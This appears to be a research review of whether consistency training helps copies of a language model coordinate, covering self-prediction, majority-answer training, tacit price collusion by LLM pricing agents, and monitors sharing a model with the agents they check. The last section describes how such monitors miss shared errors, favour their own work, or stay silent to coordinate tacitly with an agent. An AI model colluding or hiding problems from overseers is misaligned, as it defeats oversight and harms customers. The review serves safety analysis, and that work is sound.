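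The largest gap in the evidence concerns arbitrary choices. Every experiment used questions with a correct answer or requests with an appropriate response, and none told a model to match a partner. Hejabi and colleagues' results hint at what might happen with arbitrary choices. On three of their 11 datasets, the model was so weak that its majority answers were unreliable. Agreement between phrasings still rose by an average of about 2 points on those datasets, while accuracy barely changed. On the other eight, agreement rose by about 15 points. Training can therefore increase agreement without making the model more accurate, but agreement rose much more where the model's majority answers were more reliable. Two of the three weak datasets also began with fairly high agreement, which left less room to improve.

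The method's voting rules may also make the results uneven. If 15 phrasings of "name a flower" produced six roses, five tulips and four daisies, there would be no majority, and the model would learn nothing from the question. If they produced eight roses, training would move the answers to all 15 towards "rose". Voting would therefore strengthen the model's existing defaults, such as 7 or 42 when someone asks for a number, but would not help copies match on choices where the model has no default.

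## Training studies that measured agreement between copies

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a study that trains a language model for cross-context consistency and then tests whether its copies match more often on focal-point questions. Researchers who train for consistency, such as Africa and Mani, have measured other outcomes. Those who study coordination between copies, such as Ballestero and colleagues and Sinishaw and colleagues, have used existing models.

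Two studies come fairly close to a direct test of whether self-consistency improves coordination. *LLMs as Machini Moralis* fine-tunes agents to follow a chosen set of preferences, partly to make them stable across prompts. The resulting agents were more self-consistent than GPT-4o in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. But the payoffs in that game favour a particular action, so an agent with settled preferences can play it consistently without looking for a focal point. *Coopshift* (2026) has the kind of before-and-after design that a direct test would need. It compares how often an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model cooperates in five games across seven stages of training, with the same prompts and sampling settings throughout. However, cooperating is a different outcome from matching, and the training stages have purposes other than self-consistency, such as following instructions, solving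 maths problems and writing code.

The remaining evidence comes from studies that trained for related goals: a model predicting its own answers, a copy agreeing with the majority of copies, and two parts of a robot's controller planning the same motion.

### Learning to predict oneself

A copy trying to match its partner has to predict what the partner will say. If the partner runs the same model, the copy could do this by predicting its own answer. Binder and colleagues trained models to make such predictions. They recorded a model's ordinary answers, such as the country it named after "France, Japan, Portugal". They then fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 questions about such answers, for instance what the second character of the answer would be. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

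They tested the trained models on six datasets left out of training, such as sequences of animals instead of countries. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Some of this seems to be self-knowledge, because another model trained on the same records predicted less accurately. Llama 70B correctly predicted its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, reached 31.8% after training on the same facts about Llama. Additional examples did little to close the gap.

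Binder and colleagues then changed the trained GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it again on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although they hadn't trained it on questions about the new behaviour. The gap remained after they adjusted for entropy, so less varied answers don't fully explain it.

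The training gave GPT-4o a skill that should help with coordination, but its coordination hardly improved. The Schelling Point evaluation compares how often copies agree with and without an instruction to match. The untrained model's coordination gain was −0.05, meaning that its copies agreed 5 percentage points less often when told to match. After training the gain was 0, so the instruction made no difference. Binder and colleagues dismissed a small improvement on another test partly because separate fine-tuning runs can give different results, and similar caution applies to this 5-point change.

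That adjustment applies to the self-prediction results. In the coordination results, only the subtraction used to calculate the gain corrects for narrower output, so a gain of 0 doesn't show whether the trained copies matched more often overall.

The training may have failed because the self-knowledge was narrow. Binder and colleagues also tested the trained model on situational awareness tasks. It scored 0.41 on the task most like its training, compared with 0.26 for ordinary GPT-4o. Its overall score was 0.48, about the same as a control model that had practised similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt. Coordination also requires a harder prediction. In training, the model answered questions about its response to a quoted prompt, whereas in the Schelling test each copy has to predict a partner that is trying to predict it.

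They also trained Llama 70B to predict whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and it was right 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. Llama therefore showed no special insight into how a remark in its context would sway it, and a reviewer needs something like this insight to guess what a copy with a different conversation will choose. Consistency training could remove the need for this insight by stopping such remarks from affecting what copies choose.

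This null result is weak evidence about current models because it comes from one model released in 2024 and one kind of test. When Ballestero and colleagues asked open questions instead of offering lists of shuffled words, telling copies of GPT-4o to match raised their agreement by 20 points with no special training. The test may therefore have contributed as much to the failure as the model did.

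Negative findings about coordination also become outdated quickly. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that leading models struggled to coordinate with independently developed partners even in very simple environments. They attributed this to a poor understanding of the problem and weak reasoning about their partners' beliefs. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 30, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Its agents write their strategies as computer programs, and it points out that Hayler and colleagues used an older generation of models, such as GPT 5.2. Neither paper is specifically about copies, but a two-year-old result of zero from GPT-4o should carry little weight because even results from GPT 5.2 are already in dispute.

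More recent work on self-knowledge has moved from predicting single characters to describing general behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) asks a model to state a rule about itself, such as which requests it refuses, and gives the model an ordinary request as well. Its loss is

L = −E[φ(m, y)],

where m is the statement, y is the behaviour, and φ is a score that is high when the statement correctly predicts the behaviour. Training can raise the score by changing either one. A model that claims to refuse a certain request but actually complies can start refusing, or it can relax the rule.

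This is close to what coordination requires, because one run of the model has to predict what another run will do with a different prompt. A more accurate rule would improve the prediction, and behaviour that followed the rule more closely would be easier to predict. But the training objective includes no partner and no reward for making the same choice, so any benefit to coordination would be a side effect. Binder and colleagues looked for such a benefit and found almost none.

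### Rewarding the majority answer

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, trained models to agree with their own copies. In their method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment, three copies of a model answer a question separately, then each reads the others' reasoning and answers again. The method trains the model to prefer responses that agree with the majority's final answer over dissenting ones, without using the correct answers.

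The version that worked best on the larger models uses this loss:

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

Here y⁺ is a response that supports the majority and y⁻ is one that dissents. π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. Only the difference between the two logarithms matters, so the model can lower its loss by making dissent less likely, even if the majority's responses become no more likely. During training, the loss fell mostly because dissenting responses became much less likely, while the majority's responses stayed about as likely or became slightly more so.

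Two of the paper's measurements are relevant to coordination, but only one was made without letting the copies communicate. Samanta and colleagues drew 20 separate answers to each of 500 test questions and calculated the share that agreed with the most common answer. This share rose by up to 27.6 percentage points. Because all the copies had the same prompt, it measures sampling consistency. It also isn't quite the same as the chance that two copies match. If the share rose from 50% to 77.6%, for example, the chance of a match would rise from between 25% and 50% to between 60% and 65%, depending on how the other answers were spread.

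The paper's more striking result is that all three copies of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed on 43.4% of a set of school maths problems after training, up from 13.4% before. Both figures come from the final round of debate, when the copies had already read each other's work, so they don't measure coordination without communication. In the first round, before any exchange, the trained copies agreed unanimously on 27.2% of the questions, about twice the rate the untrained copies reached after debating. The training therefore evidently did more than teach the copies to give way to one another.

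Some of the increase in consistency came from the model finishing its answers within the token limit. Samanta and colleagues limited each response to 256 tokens, and the untrained model often reached the limit before giving an answer. Training made the responses shorter and nearly eliminated this problem. When the researchers removed the limit, the gains in consistency were somewhat smaller but did not disappear.

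The more serious limitation is that maths problems have correct answers, so two copies that are both right always agree. A single Qwen copy solved 23% of the same problems before training and about 44% after it. If two copies' successes were independent, both would be right 5% of the time before training and 19% after it. Across the experiments, gains in consistency closely tracked gains in accuracy, and training on the majority answer worked about as well as training on the true one. The copies probably agreed more in large part because they had become better at maths.

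Unlike a maths problem, a request to name a flower has no right answer for the copies to converge on, so training on the majority answer, like voting across phrasings, would mainly strengthen a preference the model already has. Even with maths, the method needs a useful consensus to reinforce. On a set of competition problems, the small Qwen model, limited to 256 tokens, got nothing right, and its debates produced no such consensus.

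### A consistency loss in a robot controller

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Making two action heads agree*, show more exactly what a consistency loss can do when the two sides choose at random. They studied a simulated robot arm that has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Two branches of the controller plan the same motion, one as joint angles and the other as hand positions. Both receive the same description of the situation, but a separate network generates each plan by gradually turning random noise into a path. Even when both plans are good, one may go left and the other right.

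Sun and colleagues measure coordination as agreement beyond chance:

Δ = Σ Pₖₖ − Σ qₖpₖ,

where Pₖₖ is the probability that both branches choose side k, and qₖ and pₖ are the probabilities that each branch chooses it. The second sum is the formula for matching by habit, so Δ is what remains once habit has been taken out. With two equally popular sides, its maximum is 0.5.

They then added a loss that penalises the distance between the hand position implied by one branch's joint angles and the hand position planned by the other branch. When both branches also started from the same random noise, Δ for this pair was +0.34. If each side were equally popular, the branches would agree 84% of the time instead of 50%. The loss did not connect either branch to a third, which planned the hand's orientation. The third branch's coordination with the joint branch was +0.002, which is indistinguishable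 from zero.

Without shared noise, the loss produced no coordination. In one such run, the branches chose the same side 46% of the time, compared with 52% for branches without the loss. The share of attempts in which both plans were usable also fell, from 77% to 18%. Shared noise alone was unreliable. In a simpler simulation, it could raise or lower agreement, depending only on the coordinates one branch used to represent the motion.

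The flower example helps explain these results. Suppose the software picks each copy's answer by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and reading down a list of flowers with their probabilities. With separate draws, the two untrained copies match 35% of the time. A shared draw raises this to 60% if their lists are in the same order, but lowers it to 10% if one list is reversed. If consistency training then gives both copies the average of their distributions, the match rate rises to only 38.5% with separate draws, but to 100% with a shared draw and the same order.

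Copies of a language model normally use separate random draws, so once their contexts are fixed, Δ between them is zero however they were trained. Consistency training can make them match more often only by changing how often each copy gives each answer. The large effect in the robot therefore has no counterpart in two ordinary conversations unless the copies share something that varies and that training has tied to their choices. When Sun and colleagues gave both branches a random input unrelated to the training paths, the branches learned to ignore it and did not coordinate. Labels made by sorting the training paths into two groups worked much better. Each branch learned which kind of path went with which label, and giving both branches the same randomly drawn label afterwards brought coordination almost to its maximum. A date that both copies can see could play the same role if the model's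 answers already depend on it, but consistency training might remove that dependence.

Some of their controllers agreed perfectly because both branches almost always took one particular route. Δ is then close to zero, since the branches have no variety left to coordinate. This is a failure for a robot that should be able to use either route, but in a game where two copies try to name the same flower, copies that always say "rose" would win every round.

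The result for the unlinked third branch suggests that agreement trained between one pair of contexts may not carry over to another, such as a reviewer's role that never appeared in training. This result is harder to apply to language models, because the robot's branches have separate networks, whereas copies of a language model share every weight, so training on one pair of contexts changes the model in all of them. In experiments by Hejabi and colleagues, training on paraphrases did carry over to new sets of questions. The robot result is therefore a reason to test unfamiliar roles, but only weak evidence that agreement would fail there.

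### Narrower answers after fine-tuning

Any comparison between a consistency-trained model and its predecessor must account for the possibility that other kinds of training have much the same effect. Finished models already give very uniform answers, even when the answers don't need to match. Besides their own results, Ballestero and colleagues cite Jiang et al. (2025), Shur-Ofry et al. (2024), and Wenger and Kenett (2026), who found that language models often give similar responses to open-ended requests.

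It is less clear how much of this comes from post-training, which is all the training after a model has learned from its initial mass of text. Different models learn from similar text and have similar designs, which could make their answers alike before any fine-tuning. Comparisons of the same model before and after training are more useful, and they show answers becoming less varied. Binder and colleagues needed their entropy adjustment because fine-tuning had had this effect on their models. In the debate experiments, training concentrated the Qwen model's probability on the responses that supported the majority. Both cases involved specialised fine-tuning, so they don't establish how much an ordinary chatbot's training contributes.

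Researchers can narrow a model's answers without training by lowering the temperature, so the effect of narrowing on coordination is better established. When Ballestero and colleagues did this, copies agreed more often whether the instructions asked them simply to pick an answer, rewarded matching or rewarded differing. Raising the temperature had the opposite effect. Even at the extreme settings, copies remained better than people at matching and worse at differing.

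A higher match rate after consistency training could come from a narrowing of the model's outputs that almost any fine-tuning would have caused. The fairest comparison is with a model fine-tuned the same amount for another purpose.

### Habitual and deliberate matching

There is a fairly good case that training can strengthen a model's habits. Samanta and colleagues show that a model can learn to agree with itself more often when its copies work separately, at least when they have the same prompt and the question has a correct answer. The temperature experiments suggest that the same would happen with arbitrary choices if training narrowed the range of answers. The robot study points to a limit for copies in different contexts. When their randomness is separate, pressure towards agreement helps only if it makes both sides favour the same option, and in the robot it failed to do so.

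There is very little evidence on deliberate matching. Among these training experiments, only the one by Binder and colleagues measured it, and they trained models to predict their own behavior, not to be more consistent. Their result counts modestly against the idea that a model that knows itself better will automatically coordinate better. It leaves open the simpler possibility that copies with more similar inclinations will guess each other's answers correctly without knowing themselves any better.

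If training for self-consistency improves coordination, the effect will probably be hard to see on easy questions. Current models already switch to conventional answers such as 1 when told to match, which leaves little room for improvement. The benefit should be larger where no answer is conventional and the copies' contexts would otherwise lead them to different answers.

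## Pricing agents that share a model

Researchers can measure how much customers lose when two shops settle on the same high price. Economists have also modelled competing sellers that take advice from the same language model, with the consistency of that advice as one of the variables.

The competitive benchmark is the price at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly benchmark is the price one owner of all the firms would charge. "Collusion" here always means tacit collusion, and its usual sign is a price above the competitive level.

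### Cao and Hu's model

Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, consider two sellers who ask the same language model each round whether to charge a high or a low price, and who follow its advice. Their profits depend on a number r between 1 and 2, which measures how attractive the high price is:

| Seller's own price | Profit if the rival charges high | Profit if the rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
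| High | 2r | r |
| Low | 2 + r | 2 |

With r = 1.5, two sellers earn 3 each if both price high and 2 each if both price low. If only one prices low, that seller earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each seller earns 0.5 more by pricing low, whatever the rival does.

In every round the language model is in either a high-price mode or a low-price mode, and the mode is the same for both sellers. The probability of the high-price mode is the model's propensity, θ. Each seller receives advice that fits the mode with probability ρ, the output fidelity, independently of the other seller's advice. Fidelity ranges from 0.5, where the advice is equally likely to fit either mode, to 1, where both sellers always receive the same advice. Fidelity is higher when the model's temperature is lower, and lower when sellers sometimes override the advice.

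The probability that the sellers charge the same price is ρ² + (1 − ρ)², which depends on the fidelity ρ but not on the propensity θ. The propensity determines which price they tend to share.

The propensity changes when the provider retrains the model. The provider pools both sellers' results and estimates D, the average profit after high-price advice minus the average profit after low-price advice. Retraining then updates the propensity by

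log(θ/(1 − θ)) → log(θ/(1 − θ)) + γD,

where γ is the size of the step. If high prices have earned more, the model recommends them more often.

When r = 1.5, θ = 0.5 and fidelity ρ = 0.85, the sellers match 74.5% of the time. A seller then earns 0.745 × 3 + 0.255 × 1.5, or about 2.62, by charging the high price, and 0.255 × 3.5 + 0.745 × 2, or about 2.38, by charging the low one. The high price looks better by 0.235, so a retraining step of size 1 raises θ from 0.50 to about 0.56. If ρ is only 0.75, the sellers match 62.5% of the time. A seller then earns 2.44 at the high price and 2.56 at the low one, so retraining lowers θ.

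The payoffs show where the balance tips. A rival's high price adds r to a seller's profit whichever price the seller charges, so

D = r × [P(rival high | own high) − P(rival high | own low)] − (2 − r).

The bracket measures how strongly one seller's price predicts the other's. It is largest at θ = 0.5, where it equals (2ρ − 1)². Setting D to zero at that point gives Cao and Hu's critical fidelity:

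ρ* = ½ × (1 + √((2 − r)/r)).

For r = 1.5, the threshold is about 0.789, which corresponds to a match probability of two-thirds. Below it, retraining drives θ to zero from any starting point, and competition is the only long-run outcome.

Above the threshold, the outcome depends on the model's starting propensity. At a fidelity of 0.85, a propensity that starts below about 0.154 falls to zero, and one that starts higher settles at about 0.846. At that higher level, each seller charges the high price 74% of the time, and both do so in 61% of rounds. The propensity stops short of 1 because low-price advice becomes a rare accident, and a seller who receives it usually undercuts a high-priced rival, so the low price looks profitable. Cao and Hu point out that these occasional low prices also make the collusion harder to detect. With perfect fidelity there are no such accidents, and any starting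 propensity strictly between 0 and 1 leads to full collusion.

Chance matters too if the provider retrains on little data. Cao and Hu simulated 20 markets that started at θ = 0.5 with a fidelity of 0.85. When they retrained the model after every round, 15% of the markets ended in collusion, compared with 70% when they retrained every four rounds, 95% at sixteen and 100% at sixty-four. Larger batches average out the bad runs that might push the model towards low prices. Cao and Hu therefore worry about two common practices: setting the temperature near zero for reliable output and retraining only every six to twelve months.

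### What the result depends on

Within the model, greater consistency can turn competition into collusion, but this depends on the shared mode. If the software instead drew each seller's advice separately, with the same chance of "high" for both, one seller's price would give no information about the other's. The bracket would be zero and D would be −0.5 however often the two prices happened to match, so retraining would always push prices down.

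Copies normally sample separately, so the mode would have to come from something both can see, like the shared date in the flower example. For pricing agents, this might be the morning's news about fuel costs. The model therefore supports a link between consistency and collusion only if training makes copies respond to such news in the same way rather than ignore it.

The retraining rule is also a substantive assumption. When one seller's price was high, the rival's tended to be high too, and the rule counts this in favor of the high price even though neither price caused the other. Hofstadter's superrational players reason in much the same way. A provider that compared high and low prices against the same rival price would always find the low one better. Cao and Hu argue that providers could get the necessary data because several collect user conversations by default, but that doesn't show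 that any provider trains on sellers' profits in this way.

Cao and Hu's revised paper, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (2026), adds that anything that weakens the link between the model's propensity and the prices sellers charge makes the market more competitive. Examples include using several AI providers, adding noise to the recommendations and following them less closely.

Correlation can hurt customers even without retraining. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) studies firms that predict what each customer will pay, using algorithms with similar training data or a common pre-trained model. In its game-theoretic model, customers are worse off when the firms' predictions are more correlated. As a simplified example, suppose two shops each quote a customer a high price half the time. If they decide independently,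 the customer gets two high quotes 25% of the time. If their algorithms always agree, this happens 50% of the time, though neither shop's average quote is higher.

Jo and colleagues also find that as customers become more sensitive to price, firms have a stronger incentive to accept less accurate predictions in exchange for coordination. A firm might therefore prefer its rival's algorithm to a more accurate one. This gives firms a reason to seek out a shared model, whereas Cao and Hu's account requires only that they happen to share one.

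### Copies in simulated markets

The experiments leave retraining out. The weights stay fixed, and the agents adapt only through the record of past rounds in their prompts.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each copy saw up to 100 rounds of both firms' prices, its own firm's sales and profits, and notes it had written the round before. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-run profit. They did not suggest cooperating, explain how demand worked or reveal that the rival was a language model. Each unit cost 1 to supply, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

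Fish and her co-authors ran 21 markets with each of two prompts. One prompt stressed profit again, and the other pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged 1.69 with the undercutting prompt and were higher with the profit prompt, sometimes exceeding the monopoly price. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with the profit prompt and GPT-5.2, a more capable model, and the average price was 1.79, still 22% above the competitive price.

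Consistency training might remove the effect of such differences in wording. Training the model to answer the undercutting prompt as it answers the profit prompt would probably raise prices, and training it the other way round would probably lower them. Either would make the copies more consistent, but only the second would benefit customers.

Both copies charged more than the competitive price even when the two firms used different prompts. In that pairing, the copy with the profit prompt charged less than it did against a rival with the same prompt, and it earned less than the other copy.

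In theory, firms sustain high prices by punishing anyone who cuts them. Fish and colleagues found signs of such punishment, but it was mild on average. After a rival's price fell by 0.10, a copy with the profit prompt charged about 0.01 less in the next round, and a copy with the undercutting prompt about 0.002 less. The researchers also rewound the markets and replaced a copy's notes. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised its next price by an average of 0.039, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Fear of retaliation seems to support the high prices, at least in part.

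Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used the same kind of market to test what happens when the sellers differ. Most of their agents were copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A "patient" copy had instructions to value profit in each round at 95% of profit in the round before, and a "myopic" copy to care only about the current round. They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds:

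| Sellers | Average price | Rise above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient copies | 1.80 | 22% |
| Patient 32-billion and 14-billion models | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient copy, one myopic copy | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two copies, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two myopic copies | 1.47 | about 0% |

The two myopic copies are the most informative pair about consistency. They shared a model and a goal, and their prices matched closely at the competitive level. Copies can therefore be highly predictable to each other without harming customers, as long as they predictably compete.

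Giving the copies different goals more than halved the price rise. A milder change had no such effect on GPT-4. When Fish and colleagues told both copies that earlier profit was better, the average price was 1.69, the same as with the undercutting prompt they had adapted. The copies also wrote about price wars more often than before. Keppo and colleagues made a much larger change, using myopic agents that ignored the future entirely.

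Differences in model size did little to stop collusion, though a larger and a smaller model took about 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two patient copies. The larger model tended to lead and the smaller one to follow. The two models are probably closely related, with overlapping training, so pairing them is a weaker test of diversity than a market with models from different companies.

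Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient copy with Q-learning, an older algorithm that learns by trial and error. Those markets never settled within 1,000 rounds. Prices ended 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learning agent had stopped learning and 8% above when it kept learning. Differences in how the agents choose prices seem to matter more here than differences in weights.

### Markets with several models

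The most direct comparison of sellers that share a model with sellers that use different ones is Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). Lee put four sellers in each market, each using one of four inexpensive models from different companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. In the prompts, Lee showed the models the last 20 rounds of prices and asked them to seek the highest long-run profit.

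Lee's collusion index compares the sellers' average profit π with the competitive profit π(N) and the monopoly profit π(M):

index = (π − π(N)) / (π(M) − π(N)).

The profit measure is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. A market counts as settled if prices change in at most five of its last 50 rounds.

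| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Markets that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

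The most collusive market contained two different models. Adding two Gemini sellers to a DeepSeek market also tripled its collusion index. Lee attributes this to Gemini starting with high prices and stopping its price cuts early. Claude also stops early, so prices settle at a high level when the two are mixed. Across all combinations, the index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

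The market with one of each model was much more competitive, and its customers did nearly as well as under full competition. Diversity may not be the cause, because this market also contained GPT-5 nano, and no combination with that model settled in more than five of 20 runs. Lee did not test a three-model market without it. The effects of the individual mixtures are also uncertain, since none is significant in Lee's main test after correction for the number of comparisons.

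In 14 of 20 markets, the prices set by four copies of GPT-5 nano drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that many customers bought nothing and the sellers earned little. The copies were neither competing nor colluding in any useful sense. Customers were slightly worse off than under a monopoly. Customers can therefore be harmed even when the collusion index is low, and high prices do not prove that the sellers have coordinated well.

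Lee's agents had no history to respond to in the first round, so that round is the closest to the one-shot games. Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude at exactly 2.50 in all 220 of their first moves, even at the default temperature of 1, while DeepSeek's and GPT's opening prices varied widely. Copies of Gemini and Claude also colluded more than copies of the other two models. This is consistent with the idea that consistency helps copies collude, but four models that differ in many other ways are too few to show it.

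Consistency also hurt some of the Gemini sellers. In four of their 20 markets, a strong shared habit led all four copies to open at 3.00, well above the monopoly price. They stayed there, describing the situation in their notes as stable cooperation, and earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition.

Lee's figure for the competitive price also changes the estimate of how much prices fall as sellers are added. Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient copies, 11% with four and 3% with five, but they use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, in all three cases. If demand otherwise worked as in their two-seller markets, prices with four copies were about 23% above the correct competitive price of 1.33. For five sellers, the demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.31, so prices were about 16% above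 it. Larger markets were less stable, and those with five copies never settled, but prices apparently stayed further above the competitive level than Keppo and colleagues reported.

### Other evidence on shared models

A second set of markets supports the same conclusion as Lee's. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models choose quantities to sell, and compared three same-model pairs with three pairs whose models came from different companies. The pairs colluded to a broadly similar degree, and sharing a model did not make collusion stronger.

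These results contradict any simple claim that sellers collude because they share a model. Gemini colluded with Claude, a different model, and myopic DeepSeek copies competed with each other. The results don't contradict Cao and Hu, whose mechanism requires common weights, correlated advice and retraining on pooled profits, because none of the experiments included that retraining. The experiments show that sellers can also reach high prices in another way, which depends more on each model's own disposition than on how similar the models are.

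Field evidence is suggestive but less specific. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Cao and Hu put the rise at 28%. That software was not a language model, and the finding concerns whether both rivals used an algorithm, not whether they used the same one.

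Most of these agents had no instruction against colluding, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether copies would coordinate despite a rule against it. Lee reports that in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' markets, a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, though outside enforcement did. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that agents based on GPT-5 mini were sensitive to a prompt telling them to avoid collusion. The two studies used different markets and wording, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

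### Prices as a channel between copies

Pricing agents, like the players in the repeated letter-naming games, learn from each other's past choices, which copies that choose only once cannot do. A seller can see whether its rival followed a price rise or responded to a cut, and it has hundreds of rounds in which to use this information.

In Keppo and colleagues' data experiment, the price rise fell from 22% to 7% when one of the two copies could no longer see its rival's past prices. That copy still got indirect information about those prices, because its own sales depended on what the rival charged. Repeated pricing therefore can't show how well the same copies would coordinate with no feedback at all.

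Feedback also makes it harder to predict what consistency training would do to prices. The training could make the copies' opening prices more alike, as Gemini's and Claude's already are, but most markets moved away from their opening prices within about 30 rounds. To have a more lasting effect, it would have to change how copies react to a rival's price cut. Making those reactions more uniform could support high prices if the copies all held their prices steady, or end them if they all undercut the rival.

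## What this means for monitors built from the same model as the agents they check

Customers pay more when copies in a market settle on the same high price. Unwanted agreement also harms the overseer when one copy works as an agent and another monitors it, because the monitor won't flag an error that both copies accept.

A monitor that shares a model with the agent can fail in three ways. It can make the same mistake as the agent and so not notice it. It can judge the work too leniently because the work resembles its own. Or it can notice a problem and stay silent to coordinate tacitly with the agent. Only coordination requires a shared aim, because the monitor needs a reason to hide the problem from the overseer. Shared mistakes and favouritism can occur even in a monitor whose only aim is to report every problem it finds.

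Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of its tasks and the monitor misses 20% of those errors. Then 2% of tasks contain an undetected error. If the monitor has the agent's blind spots and misses 60% of the errors, that rises to 6%, even without any coordination between the two.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much overlap this takes. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

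p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The formula also fits the example if the monitor checks each task by solving it, would get 20% of all tasks wrong, and misses the agent's errors on those tasks. If the monitor's errors are uncorrelated with the agent's, missed errors affect 2% of tasks, as before. That share rises to 6% at a correlation of one third, and at two thirds the monitor misses all of the agent's errors.

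### Making the same mistake

Even different models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models.

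Accurate models agree often just because they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured only the agreement beyond what accuracy would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Across 130 models, this measure also rose with capability. Goel and colleagues found that judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. One large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of the answers from a more accurate Llama model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that the best ones increasingly fail alike on open-ended tasks.

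Copies of one model should share even more. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then check their answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model also checked the others' errors without being told whose they were. Jin and colleagues adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, and found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the checker had produced it. A checker that accepted half of other models' errors would therefore accept roughly 70% to 90% of its own.

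Even when a model worked on a question again without seeing its first, wrong answer, it repeated the error or gave a compatible answer in 79% of cases. At that miss rate, 7.9% of tasks in the example would contain an unnoticed error. But checking an answer about an image can be nearly as hard as finding one, so stronger models that check code or arithmetic may do much better.

More consistency can make shared mistakes more or less likely, depending on whether the error is the model's usual answer. Suppose a monitor answers each yes-or-no task independently and flags any disagreement with the agent. Suppose also that the model is always right on half the tasks and wrong 20% of the time on each task in the other half. The agent then errs 10% of the time, and the monitor misses 20% of those errors because it makes the same mistake. Training the model on its majority answers would eliminate the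 errors, because the majority answer is right on every task.

Now suppose the model is wrong 60% of the time on a sixth of the tasks and always right on the rest. The agent still errs 10% of the time, but the monitor misses 60% of the errors. Training on the majority answer would make the model wrong on every task in that sixth, raising its error rate to about 17%, and the monitor would catch none of the errors. Africa and Mani's results show the same danger in models with stable faults.

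Consistency can also hide shared mistakes from the overseer. An overseer who doesn't know the right answers can still find errors by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." If two models each accept both statements, the overseer has proof of a shared error. If both accept only the false statement, they are just as wrong, but the overseer has no contradiction to find.

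Gorbett and colleagues tested this check on probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. When they trained the probes on both statements in each pair, which encourages consistent answers, the check exposed between 5% and 77% of shared errors, depending on the test. When they trained on only one statement, it exposed between 20% and 98%. Consistency training could likewise make a monitor's errors harder to find without reducing their number.

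### Favouring its own work

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. Most of the models were more likely to misjudge failing code as passing if they had written it. Ten of them made this error at most 2.2 times as often with their own code as with unrelated models' code, but GPT-5 made it 20 times as often.

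That high ratio may reflect shared mistakes more than favouritism. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A strong model's code probably fails mostly where the model has misunderstood the problem, and a copy with the same misunderstanding will approve the code.

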